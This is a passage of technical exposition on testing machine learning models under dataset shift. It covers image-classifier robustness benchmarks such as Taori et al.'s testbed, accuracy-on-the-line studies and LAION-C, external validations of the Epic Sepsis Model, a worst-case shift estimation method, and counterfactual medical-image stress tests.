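While the seed experiments tested many copies of a few models, Taori and colleagues gathered 204 different image classifiers in 2020, most of them already published, and ran nearly every available robustness test on them. They found that methods that protect a model against synthetic shifts mostly don't help with natural ones. They also found that a model's accuracy on held-out ImageNet photographs closely predicted its accuracy on several natural test sets. Many stress tests would be redundant if this were true in general, which researchers have disputed ever since.

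### The models and the test sets

The collection includes 78 standard models, trained only on ImageNet's own training set with no special attention to robustness. Another 86 have a robustness intervention, a change to the training or design that is meant to protect the model against some shift, such as adding blurred photographs to the training data. A further 30 learned from larger collections, in some cases a billion Instagram photographs. (These published counts add up to 194, which leaves ten models unaccounted for.)

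Most of the 213 test conditions are image corruptions. The testbed uses 19 types from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made from ImageNet's validation photographs, at all five severities. With 50,000 validation photographs, a full run covers

19 × 5 × 50,000 = 4,750,000 images,

which is 95 times the held-out test. The published ImageNet-C images are also compressed JPEG files, and compression alone can change a model's accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore wrote their own software to corrupt images in memory without saving them first. This brought the total to 38 variants, or about 190 test conditions.

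The natural test sets are much smaller and took more human work:

- **ImageNetV2** is a replication. Recht and colleagues repeated the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set as closely as they could and collected new photographs. People do about equally well on both sets, so the new images aren't simply harder to recognise.
- **ObjectNet**, the set of objects in unusual settings, shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and the testbed scores models only on those.
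- **ImageNet-A** consists of pictures that fooled a model. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded labelled images from Flickr and other sites, and kept the ones that a ResNet-50 misclassified.
- **ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust** contain 1,109 and 2,530 video frames, called anchors, each with up to 20 neighbouring frames that reviewers marked as similar. One test scores the anchors alone. The other scores the worst frame in each group.

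A test set built from one model's errors is hard mainly for that model and weaker ones. ImageNet-A, for example, was built from ResNet-50's errors. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, which is 0.5% for its 200 classes. Above ResNet-50's level, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The same thing happened with Swag, a language test filtered in a similar way. The best model scored 59% when Swag was published, and BERT scored 86% two months later.

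### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem of measuring robustness with two models. Model A is 80% accurate on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one. Model B scores 90% and 76%. B is better by one point if robustness is measured by accuracy on the shifted test, but A is better if it is measured by the drop in accuracy between tests, because A loses 5 points and B loses 14.

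They call A the more robust model, since B's lead on the shifted test is smaller than its lead on the standard test would suggest. To make this precise, they define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model that scores x on the standard test. They estimate β by fitting a straight line to the standard models' results, after converting each accuracy to log-odds, log(acc/(1 − acc)). Suppose standard models with 80% accuracy typically score 68% under the shift, and those with 90% typically score 81%. Then ρ is +7 points for A and −5 for B.

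B still makes fewer errors on the shifted data, so someone who expects only such data should choose B. Researchers can use effective robustness to check whether a training method improves accuracy on shifted data beyond what a generally more accurate model would achieve.

Real models can differ in the same way. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) reports how much of their standard accuracy models keep under natural shifts. EfficientNet-L2, a large image classifier, scores 88.3% on ImageNet and keeps 80.7% of that. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, scores 75.5% and keeps 93.8%. Multiplying the two figures for each model gives about 71% accuracy on shifted images in both cases. CLIP looks far more robust by this measure, but a user with only shifted images would see almost no difference in accuracy.

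A high ρ can also belong to a useless model. One ResNet-50 in the testbed, trained on out-of-focus images, has an effective robustness of +1.3 points on ImageNetV2, slightly more than EfficientNet-L2, but classifies only 31.9% of ordinary photographs correctly. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness,

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f),

where f′ is the model with an intervention and f is the same model without it. They consider an intervention useful only if both ρ and τ are positive. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist deliberately misleading changes to pixels, often fails this test. On the worst-frame test of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained models had an average ρ of +6.7 points, but for the ResNet-50 versions the average τ was −8.5.

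### Synthetic robustness predicts little about natural robustness

The table compares two ways of predicting results on natural test sets. The first column of figures gives r², the share of the variation between standard models that the fitted line explains. The other two columns give r, the correlation between a model's robustness to a synthetic shift and its effective robustness to the natural shift, for models with interventions or extra training data.

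| Natural test set | Held-out accuracy (r²) | Robustness to corruptions (r) | Robustness to adversarial attacks (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | 0.95 | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchors | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchors | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

A correlation of 0.24 explains only about 6% of the variation. For example, training a ResNet-50 with the augmentation methods DeepAugment and AugMix raised its average accuracy on corrupted images from 41.6% to 58.3%. But its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.08 points, so it did no better there than a standard model of equal held-out accuracy.

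Some individual corruptions are better predictors than the average across corruptions, but the correlation can depend on how the tester stores the images. Robustness to altered brightness correlated at 0.48 with robustness on ObjectNet when the team used the published files, but at 0.11 when it corrupted the images in memory. A correlation also doesn't mean that training on the corruption will help. One model trained on images with altered colour saturation lost only 1 point under that corruption, while an ordinary model lost 12. On video frames, however, the specially trained model lost 18 points and the ordinary model lost 19.

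Only training on larger and more varied data improved robustness on several natural test sets, and it did not do so consistently. On ImageNetV2, models trained on a billion Instagram photographs had an effective robustness (ρ) of about +1.5 points, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.23. EfficientNet-L2's accuracy dropped 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. The team also trained models on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet, and separately on fewer classes. Accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same, so more data of the same kind probably doesn't explain the gains.

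These results are consistent with the seed experiments, in which copies of ResNet-50 varied little on ObjectNet but a lot on pixelated images. Similarly, two standard models in the testbed, ResNet-50 and DPN-68, differ by 0.3 points on held-out images and by 0.2 points in effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but by 3.9 points in average accuracy on corrupted images. Held-out accuracy seems to determine performance on these natural sets much more tightly than performance on corruptions. The testbed doesn't include repeated trainings of each model, so it can't separate the effects of design and seed on the 3.9-point difference.

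### What the testbed cost

The 204 models and 213 conditions make 43,452 pairs. Testing every pair on all 50,000 validation images would take 2.2 billion predictions, more than twice the one billion that the team reports. At the spam filter's two rates, one billion predictions would cost between $10,000 and $10 million.

Even so, the team lacked the computing resources to run every test in full. Each of the four adversarial attacks takes 100 steps, and each step requires running the model forwards and backwards. The team used only 10% of the images for most models, but that still comes to 5,000 × 100 = 500,000 passes per attack, ten times the number in a held-out test. Some cells of the results are empty, and EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate model in the collection, has no average score for either corruptions or attacks.

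The billion predictions don't include any repeated training. Five retrainings of each model would have meant 1,020 training runs and five billion predictions.

### Accuracy on the line

Because the r² is 1.00, testing another standard model on ImageNetV2 yields almost no new information. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how far this pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and ran about 100,000 evaluations of these models and their intermediate versions. They plotted accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on held-out data, transforming both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

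The points usually formed a nearly straight line. R² was 0.997 for 1,060 models tested on a replication of CIFAR-10, and 0.984 for 162 models that labelled satellite images from later years. Longer training, different settings or a smaller training set only moved a model along the line. Miller and colleagues conclude that, for shifts like these, a developer can find the best model for shifted data by picking the one that does best on held-out data.

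They also give a mathematical account of how such a line can arise. Suppose there are two classes, and the inputs of each form a round cloud in d dimensions, centred at μ for one class and −μ for the other, with spread σ. A linear classifier measures each input along a direction θ of length 1 and uses the sign of the result, so its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ). Now let the shift multiply μ by a, add a step of length b in a random direction Δ, and multiply the spread by c. The shifted accuracy is Φ((a θ·μ + b θ·Δ)/(cσ)), which gives

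Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (a/c) Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (b/(cσ)) θ·Δ.

In many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so θ·Δ is close to zero and all the classifiers fall near one line with slope a/c. If the slope is 0.7, a model with 90% held-out accuracy gets 81.5% on the shifted data, and one with 99% gets 94.8%.

This reasoning requires that the shift have no connection to the model. It fails if an attacker chooses Δ after seeing θ, and it may fail if the model's pretraining data contain information about Δ. It also requires the shift to preserve the shape of the clouds. The team tested this last condition by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 with ordinary random noise and 0.93 with noise that had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images.

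The most worrying exception in the study was Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for detecting breast cancer. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new hospital. Averaging ten training runs per model did not remove the variation.

### When higher held-out accuracy goes with lower shifted accuracy

Miller and colleagues found no clear relationship on Camelyon17, but Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found a negative one in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seed and retrained the last layer of each with ten seeds for one to ten passes through the data, producing 1,000 models. For nearly every network, more passes tended to raise accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lower it at the new one.

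This can happen when a feature is helpful in one place and misleading in another. If tumour images from the familiar hospitals tend to have a darker stain, a model that learns to use the stain will improve on the held-out test but get worse at a hospital where healthy tissue has the darker stain.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such cases because of how they chose their models. When Teney's team kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the negative trend disappeared. The remaining points formed a vertical band, with similar held-out scores and very different scores under the shift. A study that selects its models by held-out accuracy would also discard the models that do best under the shift.

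The range of held-out scores among the ordinarily trained models was narrow, though. The trend became obvious only when the team added models deliberately trained to rely on different features, which few developers would do. But the team also found negative relationships, to varying degrees, when it used standard training methods on five other datasets. They appeared on four of the five, including one of scientific papers from different years. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with many irrelevant features can produce the reversal.

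The disagreement is partly about what the benchmarks measure. Researchers call a misleading pattern like the stain a spurious correlation. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shifted test can detect that a model relies on one. Under those conditions, held-out and shifted accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation, but on most popular benchmarks they do. Miller and colleagues' measurements could be correct and still give little reassurance, because the benchmarks may not contain the shifts that would expose the problem. The mathematical conditions don't establish how often such shifts occur in real use.

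Averages can also hide a reversal within a single test set. Suppose a new hospital supplies 1,000 images in two groups:

| | Group 1 (600 images) | Group 2 (400 images) | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with higher held-out accuracy | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| Model with lower held-out accuracy | 80% | 70% | 76% |

The first model does better overall, as the line predicts, but it is the worse choice for 400 of the images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups with a method called OODSelect. In widely used benchmarks they found subsets, sometimes more than half of the shifted data, on which models with higher held-out accuracy tended to be less accurate. The researchers trained thousands of models, according to MIT EECS's summary, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly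 aggregated machine-learning metrics*. Chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs.

A search for reversals will find some by chance, so the size of a subset alone proves little. The evidence is stronger when the subset matches something a doctor would recognise, as the pleural patients do. The team also separated out images that were simply hard to classify. OODSelect needs labels for the shifted data and a large set of trained models, so it adds a lot of work to a test and cannot replace one.

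### Models trained on web-scale data

Recent image models often learn from hundreds of millions of pictures from the web. In *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Salaudeen describes a tendency to assume that training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. Some early evidence supported that assumption. Feuer and colleagues compared more than 200 models and found three that kept over 90% of their ImageNet accuracy under natural shifts. All three had learned to match images with captions, using between 400 million and 6.6 billion examples.

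None of the models that could be tested under artificial shifts reached 90%. CLIP, the only one of the three with results on these shifts, kept 67.6%.

Size alone does not seem to account for the improvement. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradually increasing image changes, finds that larger models lose less accuracy, but attributes this to their higher held-out accuracy. Among DeiT3 models, the correlation between size and shifted accuracy was −0.36 after controlling for held-out accuracy. The amount a model learns in pretraining can also be a misleading guide to shifted accuracy. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (2026) constructs a case in which one dataset contains more learnable structure overall, but another gives better shifted accuracy because more of its structure is relevant to the task. This constructed case does not establish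 how often that happens.

Web-scale training also makes it unclear what counts as a shift. The blurred images in ImageNet-C are new to a model trained only on clean photographs, but a model trained on web images has already been trained on many blurred ones. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that several standard shift benchmarks have become too easy for large models, possibly because the pretraining data overlap with them. A high score may therefore mean either that the model handles unfamiliar images well or that it was trained on similar ones.

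In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tried to restore the distinction with six distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. They applied each distortion at five levels to 273 images from each of 16 broad classes, for a total of 131,040 images, about a thirty-sixth of the full ImageNet-C run. They chose that size so that a three-point difference between two models would be statistically significant. The scores of nine models pretrained on the same web collection had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10 on other common shift datasets.

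Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C is. They easily found web images that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions. A standard measure of the distance between image collections was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. Models also score lower on LAION-C, but this is weak evidence because the team tuned the hardest level of each distortion until either people or a model did no better than chance.

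Scores on LAION-C can also improve without any clear benefit to users. The best of the 58 models the team evaluated match or beat the best human observers on the distorted images, but few applications involve photographs made of smaller photographs. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to ordinary blur and noise was a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Evidence that results carry over to natural shifts is at least as necessary for distortions chosen because they almost never occur naturally.

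## Hospital risk models: estimating the worst case from data in hand

Hospitals differ in their patients, their routines and even their definitions of a disease, so dataset shift arises between them without anyone distorting the records. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan's medical centre published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals were using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer, Epic Systems, had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team measured 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

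Medical researchers use the term "external validation" for testing a model on patients from outside the data used to develop it. This is the most direct way to find such failures, but it is slow and needs a hospital's cooperation. It takes less effort for testers to search the data they already have for the mix of patients on which the model does worst.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

The Michigan team reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, and the team counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these involved sepsis. In 183 of those 843 stays, the patient had not received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged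 patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have brought forward.

Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but catch none of the missed cases. The AUC would stay at 0.63 because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

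Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, considered Epic's definition imprecise but did not call its analysis wrong. The drop from Epic's figures to 0.63 therefore reflects a change in both patients and labels, and the figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

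Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing matters. They evaluated the same model three times on 77,582 stays at the same medical centre, each time cutting off its scores at a different point in the stay.

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
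| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so a high score often reflected a suspicion the doctor already had. Some of the decline may also come from having less data early in a stay. Even so, testers could report anything from 0.47 to 0.87 for the same model at the same hospital by changing which scores they include in the evaluation.

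Differences between hospitals' patients also affect how well a model performs. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and other coexisting illnesses were more common. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median lead time of zero minutes.

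### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the new version combines many decision trees, is trained on each hospital's own records, and identifies sepsis by a clinical definition, Sepsis-3, instead of billing codes. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

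| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the original, whose AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But a hospital can't copy another's threshold, since a threshold of 14 at Michigan catches the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. If those cases count as missed, the threshold at Michigan catches 42% of sepsis cases, not 60% (last row of the table).

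False alarms remain common. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every patient who went on to develop sepsis within 12 hours. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

### What a test at another hospital requires

The predictions in these studies cost almost nothing because the hospitals were already running the model. The expense comes from collecting and labelling data, the last term of the cost formula.

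Before they could access the data, Wong and colleagues needed approval from an ethics board at each site. The sites did not share patient data, so the team ran the analysis separately at each one and combined only the results. Data collection covered two months at Emory, four at Michigan, more than 12 at MetroHealth and more than 17 in Oregon. The results appeared in February 2026, over three years after the release of the model version they describe.

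Then somebody has to decide which patients had sepsis. Review by physicians is the most trusted method, but at ten minutes per stay, the 38,455 stays in the first Michigan study would take about 6,400 hours. Wong and colleagues used software that detects worsening organ function around the time of a suspected infection. An infection counts as suspected if the patient's record shows an order for a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and at least two doses of antibiotics. This method is fast, but it misses any patient whose sepsis nobody treated. If the model also misses that patient, the evaluation doesn't count an error. Automated labels also need checking. For Kamran and colleagues, a team of analysts and engineers verified by hand that the software had found the right treatments.

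A model in use can influence its own labels. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that later define the case as sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals switched versions, so the effect was probably small. They would have preferred to run both versions without showing anyone the alerts, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

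Four successful validations also provide little evidence about how the model would perform at a fifth hospital. Each site in the study had tuned the new version to its own records, so the team tested four different trained models, and a fifth hospital would use another.

### Choosing what may change

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) proposes a way to do part of this work with a single dataset. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) funded the research, and the paper's example user is an FDA reviewer who has a finished model, labelled patient data and no access to another hospital.

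The reviewer first sorts the recorded variables, including the correct answer, into three sets. Z contains the variables whose distribution must stay the same, W those whose distribution may change, and V all the rest. The distribution of the data then factors as

P(V, W, Z) = P(V | W, Z) P(W | Z) P(Z).

The method replaces P(W | Z) with another distribution Q(W | Z) and leaves the other two factors unchanged. If the reviewer worries that other hospitals order a blood test more often, W is whether a doctor ordered the test, and Z includes the patient's age, sex and disease status. If Z is empty and W contains all the model's inputs, the result is ordinary covariate shift.

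Holding some variables fixed limits the search to the shifts the reviewer is asking about. When Subbaswamy and colleagues let all the inputs of a sepsis model vary, the worst case had a very different age distribution from the original data. That would be useful to a hospital with unusually old or young patients, but of little use to a reviewer asking about test orders. When they held age fixed, the search found a change in test ordering among patients of the same ages.

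The reviewer also chooses a fraction, 1 − α, of the patients. The method looks for the subpopulation of that size with the highest average loss, subject to two rules. It may select patients only by W and Z, and the distribution of Z must match that of the full dataset. Without the first rule, the method could just collect the model's mistakes. If a model is right for 80% of patients, for example, it could select the 20% the model gets wrong, but that group is meaningless unless its members share some recorded trait.

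The fraction, 1 − α, limits the size of the shift. No kind of patient can become more than 1/(1 − α) times as common as before, so with a fraction of 40%, the limit is 2.5 times as common.

### Calculating the worst case

Consider five equally large groups of patients with average losses of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. The mean loss is 0.17. With no fixed variables, the worst 40% of patients are the last two groups, whose mean loss is 0.30. Subbaswamy and colleagues use a formula that gives the same answer without listing every possible selection:

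R = min over η of { η + E[(μ − η)₊] / (1 − α) }.

Here μ is the average loss for patients with given values of W and Z, η is a cutoff, and (μ − η)₊ is the amount by which μ exceeds the cutoff, or zero if it doesn't. At η = 0.20, only the last group's loss exceeds the cutoff, by 0.20. That group contains a fifth of the patients, so the average excess across all patients is 0.04, and R = 0.20 + 0.04/0.4 = 0.30. A cutoff of 0.05 or 0.30 gives 0.35. Every cutoff between 0.10 and 0.20 gives the minimum, 0.30, because it separates the worst two groups from the other three.

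If some variables Z are fixed, each value of Z gets its own cutoff, η(Z). The next example has four equal groups and a fraction of 50%.

| | No test ordered | Test ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Older patients | 0.20 | 0.40 |

With nothing fixed, the worst half consists of all the older patients, and the mean loss is 0.30. This corresponds to a hospital that treats only older people. If age is fixed, the method has to take half of each age group. It selects the tested patients in both groups, and the mean loss is 0.25. This corresponds to a hospital that has the same mix of ages as before but tests everyone.

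In real data, μ and η are unknown, and there may be too many combinations of variables to average each one separately. The method therefore estimates them:

1. Split the patients into several parts, ten in the published experiment.
2. For each part, train a second model on the other nine to predict the first model's loss from W and Z.
3. Estimate the cutoff for each value of Z from the same nine parts.
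4. Select the patients in the remaining part whose predicted loss exceeds their cutoff.
5. Calculate R from the predictions, then correct it by the difference between the actual and predicted losses of the selected patients.

Flexible models tend to smooth out extremes, which would bias the estimate without the correction in step 5. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the corrected estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N patients, as it does for an ordinary average. The reviewer can therefore compute a confidence interval for the worst case.

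### Two sepsis models and a second hospital

The team tried the method on sepsis models, using 278,947 emergency department encounters from one hospital, Hospital A. Sepsis occurred in 2.1% of them. They set aside 10,000 patients for evaluation and trained two random forests with the same settings on the rest. For the second, the "robust" model, they weighted the training examples so that test orders were nearly unrelated to sepsis. They then let test orders vary while holding age, sex and sepsis status fixed.

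The estimates were checked against 96,574 encounters from Hospital B in the same network. Its patients were similar in age and sex to Hospital A's, but it tested 23% of them for lactate, a blood marker that helps doctors recognise sepsis, compared with 11% at Hospital A. In Hospital A's data, the worst-case selection reached an order rate of 23% at a fraction of 0.39. The ordinary model's estimated accuracy on that selection was close to its actual accuracy at Hospital B, which fell well within the estimate's 95% confidence interval.

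This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison between two related hospitals. Sepsis was also a third more common at Hospital B (2.8%), which would by itself lower the accuracy of a model that misses most cases. The worst case is also only an upper limit on the loss of accuracy. The model could lose much less at another hospital with the same order rate as B if doctors there chose different patients to test.

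The check suggests a compromise between full validation and none that needs little data. The team needed only Hospital B's order rate to choose which point to read on the worst-case curve, and a hospital could supply that rate without releasing patient records or labelling any cases.

The method also identified the kind of hospital where the ordinary model would do worst. As the fraction shrank, the link between test orders and sepsis weakened in the selected patients. The model should therefore do worse where doctors order tests widely instead of mainly for patients who seem to have sepsis. The kidney-injury models also depended on staff routines. But doubling the order rate reduced the sepsis model's accuracy only slightly, and Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that the model was safe under a wide range of ordering patterns. It was also more accurate at every fraction than qSOFA, a simple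 bedside score for spotting patients who are getting worse.

Accuracy is a weak basis for that conclusion. Because the team held sepsis status fixed, every selection contained about 2.1% sepsis cases. A model that never raised an alert would be about 97.9% accurate on every selection, so it would look perfectly stable. The main failure at Michigan was missed cases, which barely affect accuracy when the disease is rare. The reviewer could instead run the method on sepsis patients alone, with a loss of 1 for each missed case, but only about 210 of the 10,000 evaluation patients have sepsis. AUC doesn't fit the formula directly, because it compares pairs of patients rather than averaging individual losses.

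### How many tests one calculation can replace

The method saves work on the shifts it covers. With conventional stress testing, a reviewer might build separate datasets with order rates of 15%, 20%, 25% and so on, and would still have to decide which patients received the extra tests. The worst-case calculation covers all these possibilities with one prediction per patient. The estimate of μ doesn't depend on the fraction, so the reviewer can draw the whole curve without retraining the second model. The calculation also works before any shift has occurred, whereas the method of Leest and colleagues can only recreate a shift that has already been observed.

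However, each calculation covers only one way of dividing the features among W, Z and V. Hospital A's data had 17 input features, so there are 3¹⁷, or about 129 million, ways to divide them. Most would be meaningless, but a reviewer might reasonably want separate results for changes in age, test orders and the share of patients on a ward who develop sepsis. Letting everything vary at once would cover all of these changes, but the resulting worst case might be a mixture of patients that no hospital has.

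The result can also depend on the fraction. The robust model was significantly better than the ordinary one only at fractions of 0.1 or less, so a buyer who expects order rates like Hospital B's, which correspond to a fraction of 0.39, has no clear reason to prefer the robust model. The method provides no passing mark and no rule for choosing the fraction, so two reviewers can apply it correctly to the same model and disagree about whether it is safe.

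Small fractions also leave few patients. With an order rate of 11%, the fraction has to be about 0.11 or lower to represent a hospital that tests everyone. That leaves 1,100 of the 10,000 patients, about 23 of them with sepsis. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that the variance of the estimate grows with 1/(1 − α)², where 1 − α is the fraction, so going from a fraction of 0.5 to 0.1 requires 25 times as many patients for the same precision. With too few patients, the method may also underestimate the worst case, because the second model can smooth over a small group with high losses.

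Reweighting the data may also fail to reproduce a real change in practice. The experiment assumes that test orders depend only on sepsis status, age and sex. Doctors probably also respond to fever or a fast pulse, so the tested patients at Hospital A may look sicker than untested patients of the same age. Giving the tested patients more weight produces a population with more tests and more visible illness, whereas a hospital that tested everyone would also test many patients who look well. Subbaswamy and colleagues say that to avoid this, Z must contain enough of the variables that influence both the orders and their consequences.

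Finally, the method can make recorded situations more or less common but cannot create new ones. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit, where some events happen that never happen in an emergency department. Emergency department records therefore can't show how a model would perform in intensive care. The same applies to a new laboratory device or a group of patients the hospital has never treated.

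The method might have revealed part of the Epic model's weakness before its release. With antibiotic orders in W, it could have shown that the model did badly on patients whose treatment had not started, provided that Epic's data contained enough of their early scores. It could not have revealed the disagreement over what counts as sepsis, because reweighting patient records does not change their labels.

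## Chest X-rays and mammograms: simulated scanners compared with real ones

Image generators can redraw a patient's X-ray roughly as another scanner would have recorded it. This can help test a model on scanners missing from a hospital's records, which reweighting those records cannot do. Stammel and colleagues built stress tests from such images in 2026. They also had labelled images from the other scanners, so they could check whether performance changed on the simulated images as it did on the real ones. On chest X-rays, the simulation matched the real changes far better than ordinary alterations such as blur did. On mammograms, it was less accurate and underestimated the drop in performance.

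### How the generator changes the scanner

The team trained its generator on images labelled with the scanner and, for chest X-rays, the patient's recorded sex. It did not use any diagnoses. To convert an image x from scanner a to scanner a′, the generator works in three steps:

1. An encoder infers latent variables z from the image. These are numbers that describe what the scanner and sex don't explain, such as the shape of the patient's ribs.
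2. The tester replaces a with a′.
3. A decoder draws a new image from the same z and the new scanner a′.

The result is called a counterfactual, an image of what the scan would have looked like if one thing had been different. Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, used the same kind of generator on the same two datasets. Their decoder predicts a value μ for each pixel, and the generator carries over whatever detail the prediction missed. Because they fixed the decoder's variance, the calculation reduces to

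x′ = x + μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a).

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.62, and the decoder predicts 0.60 for the old scanner and 0.50 for the new one. The pixel's new brightness is 0.62 + 0.50 − 0.60 = 0.52. Pixels don't change where the two predictions agree, so most of the anatomy stays the same.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the conversions with a classifier trained to recognise scanners. It attributed 94% of the converted chest X-rays to the intended scanner, but only 77% of the mammograms. Image edits based on changing the patient's recorded sex also succeeded 77% of the time.

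### Matched cohorts and ordinary perturbations

Stammel and colleagues trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays from two scanners (Philips and IDC), and to sort breasts into four density categories in EMBED, a collection of mammograms. They used three architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16) with three random seeds each. In the chest X-ray scanner experiment, the team trained nine classifiers on Philips images and nine on IDC images, then tested each on images from the other scanner. They ran similar experiments for recorded sex, for scanner and sex together, and for three mammography scanners, training 81 classifiers in total.

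Pneumonia appeared in 6.1% of the test images from one chest scanner and only 2.0% from the other. This difference would have affected average precision, which summarises how many of a classifier's positive results are correct across different thresholds, even if the scanners' images looked identical, because a classifier that guesses at random scores roughly the share of patients who are ill. The team therefore discarded images until the real cohort from the new scanner had the same mix of pneumonia and age groups as the original one. For mammograms, it matched the density categories and measured AUC. Matching removed a lot of data, and the smallest cohort, women on the IDC scanner, had 910 images and 65 cases of pneumonia.

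For comparison, the team applied five ordinary perturbations to the original test images: gamma correction (which mainly changes the mid-tones), higher contrast, higher brightness, sharpening and blur. The severity of each perturbation was the same for every classifier and shift.

### How closely the tests followed the real change

The table gives the correlation between the change in score on the test images and the change on the matched real images. The last column is the share of results in which the counterfactual test got the direction right.

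| Shift | Results compared | Counterfactual images | Best ordinary perturbation | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, scanner | 18 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Chest X-ray, recorded sex | 18 | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Chest X-ray, both | 36 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
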